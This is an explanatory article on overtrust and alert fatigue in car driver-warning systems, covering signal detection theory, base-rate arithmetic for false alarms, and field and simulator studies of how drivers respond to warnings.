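# Overtrust and alert fatigue in vehicle driver-warning systems

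## What are driver-warning systems, overtrust and alert fatigue?

A driver-warning system alerts the driver to a danger or a lapse and leaves the response to the driver. It may light a symbol, sound a tone, shake the steering wheel or, in recent research prototypes, speak a sentence. Such systems are now common in new cars. In *Use of in-vehicle technologies*, Pyta, Verwey and colleagues (2022) found blind spot monitoring in 63% of the new cars and vans sold in New Zealand in 2020, but speed assistance in only 12%. Many of these systems also work. *Advanced driver assistance*, a page from IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, lists blind spot detection and front crash prevention among the features that reduce real-world crashes.

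Driver-warning systems carry two hazards, overtrust and alert fatigue. Overtrust is trust in a system beyond what its reliability justifies. It can lead to overreliance, a behaviour in which the driver checks less, acts late or follows wrong advice. Alert fatigue is a weaker, slower or absent response to warnings after the driver has received many of them, and it includes switching them off. The same driver can have both in the same car, although one seems to involve too much trust and the other too little.

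### What the systems sense and when they warn

Forward collision warning tracks the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. It alerts the driver when the gap is so short that a crash is imminent, and the driver must then brake or steer. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, stresses that the warning system takes no action itself. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that applies the brakes.

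Lane departure warning uses a camera to follow the lane markings and alerts the driver as the car approaches or crosses one, so that the driver can steer back. Blind spot detection registers vehicles in the next lane that the driver may not see, and the driver must wait until the lane is clear before moving over. Unlike with lane departure warning, drivers may glance at the blind spot indicator before they act, so they also get information from it when it is dark.

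Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the limit, which it takes from road signs or a digital map. Cars respond to speeding in different ways, and the European Union's rules, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2023), list four functions: a cascaded acoustic warning, a cascaded vibrating warning, haptic feedback (a signal the driver feels) and speed control. In a cascaded warning, a light comes on first, and the sound or vibration follows if the driver keeps speeding. In the haptic version, the accelerator pedal pushes back against the foot, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) in its response to the draft rules. The first three functions rely on the driver to slow down, but speed control slows the car itself, so it is not purely a warning.

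A driver monitoring system uses sensors pointed into the cabin, usually a camera, to detect where the driver is looking or whether the driver seems drowsy. Its warnings prompt the driver to pay attention or rest. The case for these systems is that risk rises quickly when drivers look away from the road. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

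Monitoring matters most with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must supervise at all times. NHTSA summarizes the driver's duty at this level as "You Drive, You Monitor". Because the driver has little left to do, the car has to check that they are supervising, which it does with attention reminders. UN Regulation 171, in the 2024 text on EUR-Lex, sets deadlines for these reminders. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away from the road must get a request to look back within 5 seconds. If the driver does not look back, the request must intensify within another 3 seconds, with sound or vibration. An instruction to take over the controls follows at most 5 seconds after that. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a safe stop, no later than 10 seconds after the first intensified request. This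 response must therefore begin at most 18 seconds after the driver looks away. A parallel sequence applies when the driver's hands are off the wheel. An April 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would revise the monitoring and the warnings, so these timings may change.

In the newest kind of system, still at the research stage, a language model (an AI model that generates text) writes the warning. Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, starts from a complaint about fixed messages. A tired driver who is on the phone while changing lanes in heavy traffic gets "Please focus on driving", which addresses none of those things. Inoshita's design classifies the driver's emotion, the driver's behaviour, the traffic and the car's manoeuvre from camera footage, and gives each label a risk between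 0 and 1. It multiplies each risk by the classifier's confidence and takes a weighted sum:

*R* = 0.35 × emotion + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.20 × traffic + 0.20 × manoeuvre

For that driver, weariness scores 0.8, the phone 0.8, a traffic jam 0.6 and the lane change 0.6. With full confidence in every label, *R* is 0.72, above the 0.6 threshold for high risk. The language model receives the score and a record of recent behaviour, and must write a message of at most 15 words in a gentle, warning or urgent tone. Inoshita tested the messages on recorded clips, with other language models as judges, so the results do not show how drivers would react.

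Two other prototypes use vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving*, present a system that detects risky driving and comments on it aloud in a tone the driver picks, such as neutral, humorous or analytical. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, focus on the timing of warnings rather than their wording. Their model analyzes dashcam video and chooses at each step whether to stay silent, alert the driver, or hold the warning back and gather more evidence.

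### The four outcomes of a warning decision

Whatever it senses, a warning system either warns or stays silent, and the danger is either there or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Real danger | No real danger |
|---|---|---|
| **System warns** | Hit | False or unnecessary alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Designers choose a threshold, the amount of evidence at which the warning fires. A lower threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct silences into false alarms. A higher one does the reverse, and only better sensing reduces both errors. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe the usual choice in safety-critical industries as fail-safe, meaning that engineers set thresholds very low because they fear misses most, and most alarms are therefore false. Real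 danger is also rare on the road, which raises the share of false alarms even with a good sensor.

The top right cell of the table combines two kinds of alarm that drivers tell apart, though standard signal detection theory treats them as the same type of error. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which have no real threat behind them and no cause the driver can see, from unnecessary alarms, which have a cause the driver can see but which the driver did not need. A tone on an empty road is a false alarm, while a tone because the car ahead is slowing to turn off is unnecessary if the driver has already seen it.

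### What drivers do with warnings and with silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguished compliance, which is responding when a system warns, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while the system gives no warning. Meyer's example was a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by leaving the carburettor alone because there has been no warning.

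The distinction is more than verbal, because researchers can measure the two separately. Wiczorek and Meyer did so with students who sorted faulty products from good ones, first alone and then with an automated aid. They used the criterion *c* from signal detection theory, which expresses how much evidence a person wants before acting:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of real problems on which the person acts, *F* is the share of harmless cases on which the person acts, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Compliance is how much *c* falls when the aid signals a problem, and reliance is how much *c* rises when the aid signals none.

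In an invented example, a driver without any aid brakes in 80% of dangerous moments and 20% of harmless ones, which makes *c* zero. When a warning sounds, the same driver brakes in 95% of dangerous moments and 50% of harmless ones, so *c* drops to −0.82 and compliance is 0.82. When the system is silent, the driver brakes in 60% and 5%, so *c* rises to 0.70 and reliance is 0.70. Mathematically, the two measures can vary independently, so compliance could fall to zero while reliance stayed at 0.70.

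Two older terms, misuse and disuse, apply to automation in general. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used misuse for overreliance, which can result in poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse for neglect or underuse. They held that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate, meaning how often the danger occurs. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

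Misuse leads to two sorts of mistake, which the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied as automation bias. An omission error is a failure to notice a danger because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, without checking it or in spite of other evidence. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports an experiment in which eighty students did simplified flying tasks on a screen, half of them with an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aided students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Of six events that the aid failed to flag, they missed 2.44 on average, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a prompt that the gauges or map contradicted, and the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. They still did better across all 100 events, with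 about 89 correct responses against 84 for the students without an aid.

Drivers can make both kinds of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, as one of its case studies. A simple tone leaves limited room for commission errors, since about the worst it can do is make a driver brake or swerve needlessly. The content of written or spoken advice can be wrong in many more ways. The word "overreliance" is slightly misleading because it covers both too much reliance in Meyer's sense and too much compliance.

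### What trust rests on

The students in Skitka's experiment relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, thinking it flagged about 81% of events when it actually flagged 94%. This suggests that trust and behaviour should be treated separately, as Lee and See do. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance (a term they use more broadly than Meyer does) is behaviour, and it depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence as well as trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse.

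In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that trust in automation has three bases, performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See built their review around them. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether the user can understand it. Purpose is why the designers made the system and whether the user is using it for that. For a collision warning, Lees and Lee describe performance as its ability to help the driver avoid a crash, process as the way its sensors and algorithms identify a hazard, and purpose as the set of situations in which the designers meant it to sound.

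This explains why Lees and Lee expected the two kinds of needless alarm to have different effects. An unnecessary alarm weakens trust based on performance, but the driver can see what triggered it and so learns something about the system's process. A false alarm weakens trust based on either. Lee and See add that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with only one, so a driver who understands how a warning works may keep trusting it after an occasional mistake that would make another driver lose trust.

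### One driver, one week

A hypothetical driver has a new car with forward collision warning and blind spot detection. On Monday and again on Tuesday, the collision warning sounds on an empty road, and she brakes hard but sees no hazard. On Wednesday it sounds because the car in front is slowing to turn off. She had already seen the car slowing, but she can at least tell what caused the warning. When it sounds on the empty road again on Thursday, she keeps her foot on the accelerator. She has stopped complying with the warning, which is alert fatigue. If she turns the warning off, that is disuse. In either case, she may miss a warning about a real hazard.

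The blind spot light, meanwhile, has been right every time she has looked. At the start of the week she checked the light and then glanced over her shoulder, but by Thursday she checks only the light. On Friday the sensor fails to detect a motorcycle riding beside her. The light stays dark, and she begins to change lanes. This is a miss by the system and an omission error by the driver, whose error was made more likely by the system's good performance that week.

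Her two habits may even support each other. She might reason that a car that gives needless warnings would surely detect a motorcycle. That reasoning is partly right for a single system with a low threshold, since a low threshold makes misses rarer, but she has applied it to a different system. Lee and See would say that her trust has low functional specificity, meaning that she trusts the car as a whole rather than each function separately.

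Researchers study the two hazards together because a change aimed at one can affect the other. If a manufacturer raises a collision warning's threshold to reduce false alarms, the remaining warnings deserve more attention, but the system also misses more hazards, so drivers have less reason to trust its silence. Better sensors would reduce both errors, but a driver whose system almost never fails gets little practice in catching failures. Measures against overtrust can also contribute to alert fatigue, because the attention reminders that keep a Level 2 driver watching the road are themselves warnings that a driver can tire of.

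## Why can a good sensor still produce mostly false alarms?

Even a very good sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, when cheap, reliable radar was becoming available for cars. They granted that engineers could build systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but argued that collisions have a very low base rate. Harmless moments outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that a small error rate among the harmless moments produces more warnings than the dangerous moments do.

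### The arithmetic of rare danger

Suppose that a system decides at regular moments whether to warn. The base rate *b* is the share of moments that are dangerous, and the hit rate *h* is the share of dangerous moments in which the system warns. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless moments in which it warns anyway, so it covers unnecessary alarms as well as false ones. Out of all moments, a fraction *bh* bring a true warning and a fraction (1 − *b*)*f* bring a needless one. Dividing the true warnings by all warnings gives Bayes' rule:

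*P*(danger | warning) = *bh* / [*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

A system might catch 99% of dangers and give a false alarm in 1% of safe moments, on a road where 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million moments there are 100 dangers, and the system warns of 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 moments. Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings, or about 1%, are true.

Catching the last danger would hardly help, since 100 true warnings in 10,099 is still about 1%. The false-alarm rate, *f*, matters much more. Half of the warnings are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires *f* = *bh*/(1 − *b*). With these numbers, that is 0.000099, or about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the base rate. The false-alarm rate therefore has to fall a hundredfold before a warning is as likely to be true as false. For nine warnings in ten to be true, it would have to fall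 to about 1 in 91,000.

A 1% false-alarm rate means that the system gives a warning in 1% of harmless moments. In this example, 99 of every 100 warnings the driver gets are false, though the rate is easily misread as meaning that only 1 in 100 is.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold lowers *f* but causes more misses. How many more depends on how the evidence is distributed. Suppose it follows normal curves of equal width in safe and dangerous moments, the textbook assumption in signal detection theory. Moving the same sensor from *f* = 1% to *f* = 1 in 10,000 then lowers the hit rate from 99% to about 82%. In a million moments, false alarms drop from 9,999 to 100, misses rise from 1 to about 18, and the share of warnings that are true rises to about 45%.

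Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. If *p* is the probability of danger at some moment, a warning is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a needless warning. A designer who considers a miss 1,000 times as harmful as a needless warning should therefore set the system to warn whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 1,001. This reasoning is sound given its assumptions, and it underlies the fail-safe thresholds that Wiczorek and Meyer describe.

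The harm from needless warnings isn't always small or fixed, because a driver who gets too many may start to ignore them. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007), an MIT thesis on forward collision warning, allows for this. It plots, for each possible threshold, the probability that a warning leads to a successful escape against the probability that it is unnecessary. The curve can shift because a successful escape depends partly on the driver's response. Designers who treat a crash as infinitely bad will choose the earliest possible warning. If drivers then start to ignore the alerts, the curve sinks towards the diagonal, where the warning makes no difference to the outcome.

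### Time to brake

For forward collision warning, the threshold is largely a matter of timing. A driver who must stop for an obstacle covers some distance while reacting and more while braking, so the warning has to come at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. Jones works this through for a stationary object on a highway, with the car travelling at 60 mph (88 feet per second) and braking hard at 0.8 g. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 284 feet, which at that speed is 3.2 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 3 seconds, perhaps because of distraction or because earlier alerts were wrong, needs about 420 feet, or nearly 5 seconds. One who takes 6 seconds needs more than 7. Steering around the object takes less room, 229 feet with the quick reaction, but only works if the next lane is free.

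There is a strong case for warning early, but most conflicts that look like crashes 5 seconds ahead resolve themselves. Jones gives two reasons why early warnings are more often needless. Sensors are less accurate at long range and may place a roadside object in the car's lane. The system also has to predict what everyone will do next, which would be a problem even with perfect measurements. For example, a car on a bend points at a parked vehicle for a fraction of a second, and a simple algorithm that projects the car's path straight ahead will predict a collision. Waiting would settle many of these cases, which is why Wang, Li and Zhou's dashcam model can delay a warning, but each second of delay leaves the driver one second less to brake.

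### Warnings counted on the road

In an early large test, 96 drivers in Michigan borrowed Buick LeSabres from a small fleet. According to NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005), the cars combined radar with a camera, a digital map and the tracks of other vehicles to identify objects in their path. Even so, stationary roadside objects triggered about half of the warnings from the first version of the software. Drivers disliked these warnings so much that engineers rewrote the software during the test, and the last 66 drivers used the final version.

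Lees and Lee summarize that final phase as 49,000 miles of driving, with about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. But the 49,000 miles cover only driving without adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps the gap to the car ahead. NHTSA counted 1.44 warnings per 100 miles in that driving, compared with 0.38 with adaptive cruise control on and 1.1 overall. These counts exclude a milder visual caution about following too closely or closing in, which was displayed for about 9% of the time in manual driving above 25 mph.

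The 0.45 seems to count only warnings about things outside the car's path as false. By that count, fewer than half of the warnings were false, compared with 99% in the worked example. *Evaluation of an Automotive Rear-End Collision Avoidance System* (Najm, Stearns and colleagues, 2006), an independent analysis of the same drivers, found that warnings about things outside the car's path made up 44% of the total, which works out to almost the same rate per mile. It also found that 28 warnings, or about 3%, pointed to a possible impending rear-end crash.

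A rough calculation shows how well this fits the 1997 argument. At an average of 30 mph, 100 miles takes 12,000 seconds. If the system made one decision per second, one warning per 100 miles means a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 12,000, slightly better than the rate that made half of the warnings true in the example. But Najm and colleagues' true warnings came only about once in 3,500 miles, or some 400,000 seconds, so danger was about 40 times rarer than in the example.

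The Michigan engineers also faced the threshold problem when deciding whether the system should warn about a stationary object that the radar has never seen moving. It could be a car stopped in the lane, but it is usually a sign or a mailbox. Such objects caused 36% of the warnings in manual driving, while vehicles already stopped in the lane accounted for less than 1%. Of 240 warnings about stationary targets, only one involved a real vehicle in the path and was justified by speed and distance. NHTSA's report concluded that the most compelling improvement would be to drop these warnings and keep those for vehicles that the radar had seen moving before they stopped. That would remove over a third of the warnings, but it would mean accepting that the system would miss a rare but serious hazard.

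Simulation results are less clear. Lees and Lee cite an analysis of four warning algorithms in four common pre-crash scenarios, in which the false-alarm rate ranged from 14.5% to 74.6% across algorithms and scenarios. They used the top of this range to justify an experiment in which 12 of 17 alarms (71%) were needless. But the 71% is a share of warnings, whereas the simulation probably estimated the chance of a false alarm within a given scenario, and most ordinary driving resembles none of the four scenarios. The range is therefore better evidence that the choice of algorithm matters than of what share of a driver's warnings would be false.

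Production cars have warned more often than the Michigan prototypes. *Long-Term Driver Adaptation to a Forward Collision Warning System with Automatic Braking* (Nodine, 2016) reported 6,035 warnings in 300,000 miles from 38 drivers of the 2013 Cadillac SRX, or about 2 per 100 miles. Individual drivers' rates ranged from 0.07 to 10 per 100 miles, so the average is a poor guide to any one driver's experience. The same cars braked automatically only 58 times, about once for every 100 warnings. Automatic braking acts later than a warning, when fewer conflicts can still resolve on their own.

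Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, studied a 2016 Range Rover Evoque and a 2017 Volvo S90. Their 37 drivers received 2,033 warnings in about 50,000 miles, or 4 per 100 miles. Analysts reviewed video of each warning and rated a crash as both possible and imminent in nine cases. The Evoque gave 1,790 of the warnings and the Volvo 243, although drivers used the two models for similar amounts of time. Almost all of the difference was in warnings where a crash was unlikely, and the researchers trace it to a few Evoque drivers who had chosen the most cautious distance setting. The Evoque had four imminent cases and the Volvo five, so the extra warnings brought no visible gain there, though a gain could easily be missed with numbers this small. These models are now about ten years old, and newer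 sensors and software may well do better.

### What counts as a true warning?

The share of true warnings depends heavily on what the word "true" means.

| A warning is true if there was... | Study | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| a target in the car's path | Najm and colleagues | 56% |
| a moving vehicle in the same lane throughout the approach | NHTSA, manual driving | 27% |
| a possible impending rear-end crash | Najm and colleagues | 3% |
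| a relevant vehicle in the roadway | Seaman and colleagues | 98% |
| a possible crash | Seaman and colleagues | 8% |
| a possible and imminent crash | Seaman and colleagues | 0.4% |

If a warning counts as true only when it prevents a crash, almost all warnings are false. NHTSA's field study of collision warnings on heavy trucks recorded no rear-end crashes of the type the systems are meant to prevent in more than 3 million miles of driving. The warnings may have prevented some, so the risk without them could be higher. Still, a car that warned once per 100 miles would give 30,000 warnings over 3 million miles.

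The main limit of the argument from base rates is that a warning can be useful without preventing a crash, for example if it makes a driver look up or leave a longer gap. Counting such cases raises the base rate, which helps exactly as much as a better sensor would. If 1 moment in 100 deserves a warning instead of 1 in 10,000, half of the warnings from the system with 99% hits and 1% false alarms are correct. Seaman and colleagues report that Parasuraman and colleagues themselves thought detecting possible collisions might be more practical than detecting impending ones, provided that false alarms became so rare that they were hardly noticeable.

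Under a broader definition, many false alarms become unnecessary ones instead. Seaman and colleagues' analysts found that only 2% of the warnings had no relevant vehicle to trigger them, though their method may have missed some of these. In another 90%, there was a vehicle but a crash was unlikely. In the Michigan test, 44% of warnings concerned objects outside the car's path, so the comparison suggests that sensors have become much better at recognizing what is on the road. But a sensor that faces the road cannot measure whether the driver needs a warning. Only 3% of the Michigan warnings came after the driver's eyes had been off the road for at least 1.5 seconds. Najm and colleagues suggested that later systems should also monitor the driver, starting with which way the driver's face is turned.

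## What do repeated false alarms do to a driver's response?

Researchers call alert fatigue caused by false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. The driver may have stopped believing the warning, as the name implies, or may have got used to the sound or find it too annoying to put up with. A designer needs to know which of these is happening, since a new sound might help a driver who has got used to the old one but wouldn't make an unreliable system more believable.

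### Disbelief, habituation and annoyance

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz demonstrated the cry-wolf effect in experiments he published as a book in 1984. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Participants got a three-minute warning of an electric shock, during which they could pay to weaken it by pressing a pedal. The experimenter then cancelled the shock. Over repeated rounds, participants became less likely to press the pedal, pressed it fewer times and took longer to start. Breznitz also found that protective behaviour could recover markedly after a true alarm.

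That recovery is what disbelief predicts, because someone who treats each warning as evidence should count the true ones too. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, makes the prediction more exact. After *T* true warnings and *F* false ones, the estimated chance that the next warning is true is

*P*(next warning is true) = (*T* + 1) / (*T* + *F* + 2)

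A driver with no experience of the system starts with an estimate of 1/2 that an alarm is true. One false alarm lowers the estimate to 1/3, and a true alarm after that brings it back to 1/2. Drivers don't calculate this, but the formula shows how they would respond if they relied only on their belief about the alarms. The share of false alarms would matter more than their number, and their order would make no lasting difference.

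Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. In its simplest form, it does not depend on whether the warnings are true, so repeated correct warnings should also weaken the response. The response should recover after a long pause or a change of sound.

A driver can hear a warning, believe it and still be annoyed by it. Annoyance probably depends on how loud and insistent the warning is, and it probably takes more than half an hour to build up. It may appear first in drivers' ratings, or in a decision to switch the system off, while the response to each warning stays much the same.

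### One sound, two kinds of needless alarm

Lees and Lee's simulator experiment provides a useful test of habituation, although they did not design it for that purpose. In the experiment, 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 drove along a city road at 35 mph for about 27 minutes. Each driver met 17 events, five of which required braking or steering to avoid a crash. In four of these, the danger developed slowly enough for the driver to watch, for example when a parking car pulled out into the driver's lane. In the fifth, which came at the end, a parked car pulled out without notice. The other 12 events were harmless versions of the slow ones. Lees and Lee divided the drivers into four groups of 16.

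| Group | Warnings of real danger | Needless alarms | Mean trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | none | 3.3 |
| False alarms | 5 | 12, before or after the harmless events | 2.5 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 5 | 12, at the harmless events | 3.8 |
| No system | none | none | not applicable |

The two unreliable systems were each right 29% of the time. Drivers braked after 35% of the false alarms and slowed by an average of only 0.23 metres per second, but they braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by 3.35 metres per second. The type of alarm explained about 70% of the variation in slowing after allowing for the other factors (partial eta squared of 0.70). For how often drivers braked, Lees and Lee report a correlation of 0.97, though the usual conversion from their test statistic gives about 0.48.

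Much of this gap is unsurprising, because the drivers with unnecessary alarms had a vehicle in front of them to brake for. Drivers in the other groups also braked at the same harmless events, but less often. The four slow dangers are a better test, because all three groups with a system heard the same warning for the same reason. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. They and the accurate group also slowed more than the drivers with false alarms or no system (partial eta squared 0.35). Drivers with false alarms swerved more, as did those with no system, and Lees and Lee infer that they had waited until braking was no longer enough. System type also explained about 20% of the variation in trust. The false-alarm group trusted its system least, and the difference between the other two groups was too small to count as reliable.

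Habituation can't easily explain this pattern. Both groups with needless alarms heard the same sound equally often in the same half hour, so both should have habituated to it equally. Yet the drivers with unnecessary alarms responded more readily than the group with accurate alarms, which had heard the sound only a few times.

Disbelief fits better if drivers counted an unnecessary alarm as broadly correct. After 5 true warnings and 12 false ones, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next warning is true at 6/19, or 0.32. If all 17 count as true because each pointed to a real vehicle, the probability is 18/19, or 0.95.

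Another possibility is that the unnecessary alarms worked as training. The dangerous events were more severe versions of the harmless ones, so 12 warnings about parking cars and drifting trucks may have taught drivers to watch such vehicles closely. Lees and Lee observed that these drivers often reacted before the warning sounded, so those reactions can't have been compliance with it. Their paper leaves open whether the alarms made drivers better at spotting hazards or just quicker to brake for anything.

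Half of the drivers in each group had a distracting task, searching a list of phrases on a touchscreen for small payments. Distracted drivers took their foot off the accelerator sooner with any of the three systems, including the false-alarm system, than with none. Among drivers without the task, those with false alarms or an accurate system reacted more slowly than those with no system. So a system with a record of false alarms could still prompt a driver who was looking away, but it did not help one who was already watching the road. Distraction had no measurable effect on trust, and neither the system nor the distraction made a significant difference at the final, sudden event. However, with only eight drivers in each combination of system and task, the experiment could detect only large effects.

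### Does a visible cause protect trust?

Lees and Lee built a fuller classification of alarms from the three bases of trust: purpose (whether the designer intended the alarm), process (whether the driver could predict it) and performance (whether it was useful).

| Intended by the designer | Predictable to the driver | Useful | Type of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unnecessary |
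| Yes | No | Yes | Incomprehensible |
| Yes | No | No | Unappreciated |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fortuitous |
| No | Yes | No | Inadvertent, or nuisance |
| No | No | Yes | Unforeseen |
| No | No | No | False |

Lees and Lee's experiment covered only accurate, unnecessary and false alarms. Nuisance alarms deserve more attention than they have had, because roadside objects and vehicles in the next lane typically trigger them, and these set off many of the warnings in the Michigan field test. A driver can learn that a certain sign always triggers the warning and still find the warning pointless. Lees and Lee expected such alarms to help drivers understand the system but damage its credibility.

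In *Cooperative warning systems*, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) repeated the comparison between false and unnecessary alarms with 80 drivers in a simulator. The warnings concerned road users hidden from view, such as a pedestrian behind parked cars, whom a car could detect only through data from other vehicles or roadside sensors. Each driver met 12 real conflicts. Some had a system that was always right, and others had one that also gave eight false or eight unnecessary alarms, which made it 60% reliable. False alarms reduced compliance, measured by how early and how hard drivers braked, and lowered drivers' ratings of the system, but unnecessary alarms did neither. Even with the unreliable systems, drivers braked earlier and had fewer near misses than they did without warnings.

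Naujoks and colleagues report, however, that an earlier simulator study by Cotté and colleagues (2001) found that both kinds of alarm reduced compliance. The results may differ because the two studies applied the label "unnecessary" to different kinds of alarm. In Cotté's study the apparent causes were objects at the side of the road, so Lees and Lee would probably have called these nuisance alarms. Naujoks and colleagues used pedestrians at the kerb and cyclists waiting at junctions, who might really have moved into the car's path. To preserve trust, a visible cause may have to look like something that could have become dangerous. If so, the roadside warnings in Michigan would have done more harm than the phrase "visible cause" suggests.

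Naujoks and colleagues also found that false alarms reduced compliance only when a tone accompanied the picture on the windscreen display. Disbelief alone does not predict this difference, because the same share of warnings was false with or without the tone. The researchers suggest that drivers forgive a mistaken warning more easily when it is less urgent, and they recommend less urgent designs for early warnings. Annoyance is a plausible explanation, but the tone was soft, and braking doesn't measure annoyance directly.

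Other experiments support the basic effect without separating its causes. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles* (Bliss and Acton, 2003), 70 drivers in a simulator received collision alarms that were 50%, 75% or 100% reliable. They responded to the alarms and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable, both with alarms from the console and, in a second experiment, with alarms that had a spatial direction. Yet drivers still failed to avoid collisions after reliable alarms, so trusting a warning does not guarantee avoiding a collision. In *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* (Abe, Itoh and Tanaka, 2002), false alarms also lowered trust and delayed braking, although missing alarms lowered trust even more.

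### How fast belief fades and returns

Two Swedish simulator studies tested how few false alarms it takes to change drivers' behaviour. Both used an alert to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Such alerts depend on the emergency vehicle's predicted route, so they will be false whenever it turns off that route.

*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* (Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz, 2023) describes an experiment in which 110 people drove on a motorway for half an hour. A control group got no alerts, and the others got three, each either true or false. The researchers measured how long drivers took to move over after the emergency vehicle came into view. Drivers took 17.5 seconds on average with true alerts, compared with 21.1 seconds in the control group. At the third event, drivers who had received only true alerts took 14.2 seconds, while those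 who had received at least one false alert took 18.3, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Drivers who had received two false alerts took slightly longer than those who had received one (19.8 seconds against 17.6), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Practice may explain part of this apparent cry-wolf effect. By the third event, drivers with only true alerts had already moved over for two emergency vehicles, while the others had met one or none. Drivers in the control group also got faster with practice. Comparing each group's response to its first emergency vehicle removes that advantage, and the apparent harm disappears. Drivers with no earlier alert took 21.8 seconds, those with one earlier false alert took 17.9, and those with two took 19.8.

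The follow-up is more convincing because it gave every driver the same mix of alerts and varied the order. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, gave 80 drivers two true alerts and one false one. The false alert came first for half of the drivers and second for the rest. This time the measure was how many seconds the driver delayed the emergency vehicle.

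| Order of alerts | Delay at first true alert | Delay at second true alert |
|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 1.58 s | 3.6 s |
| False, true, true | 8.45 s | 3.95 s |

At their first true alert, drivers who had just had a false one took more than five times as long to respond as drivers with no earlier alerts. By the second true alert, most of that difference was gone. This pattern fits Laplace's rule well. At the first true alert, the rule puts the probability that the alert is true at 1/2 for drivers with no experience and 1/3 for those who have just had a false alarm. By the second true alert, both groups have had one true and one false alert, so the probability is 1/2 for both. Habituation predicts that responses decline steadily from one alert to the next, which would not explain why the drivers who started with a false alarm recovered.

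Drivers who had already received a false alert responded faster to their first emergency vehicle in the 2023 study, but much more slowly in the 2026 study. The studies also differed in their measures, alerts and drivers' ages, and neither shows which of these differences matters. The 2026 study gives better evidence on the effect of order because the researchers designed the experiment to test it, but its result rests on two measurements per driver.

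The follow-up also compared a spoken alert with a written one on the instrument panel. Drivers delayed the emergency vehicle by 3.4 seconds with the spoken alert and 5.4 seconds with the written one. The 2023 study had found no difference, but its written alert was in English for Swedish drivers and told them only to be careful, while the spoken one told them to give way. Weibull and colleagues used the same Swedish message in both forms for the follow-up. The effect of false alerts did not differ significantly between the two forms, which does not support Naujoks and colleagues' idea that sound makes false alarms more harmful.

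In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, drivers' physical readiness to steer or brake was the first part of their response to fade. The drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and at each of five pedestrian crossings the car asked them to watch the road. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out and the driver had to brake. Every driver looked up at every request, after 0.7 seconds on average, but they did not always move a hand towards the wheel or a foot towards the brake. By the third request, among drivers who had not yet had to brake, three of six had readied their hands and none of four had readied their feet. Among those who had braked twice, all three had readied their hands and all four had readied their feet.

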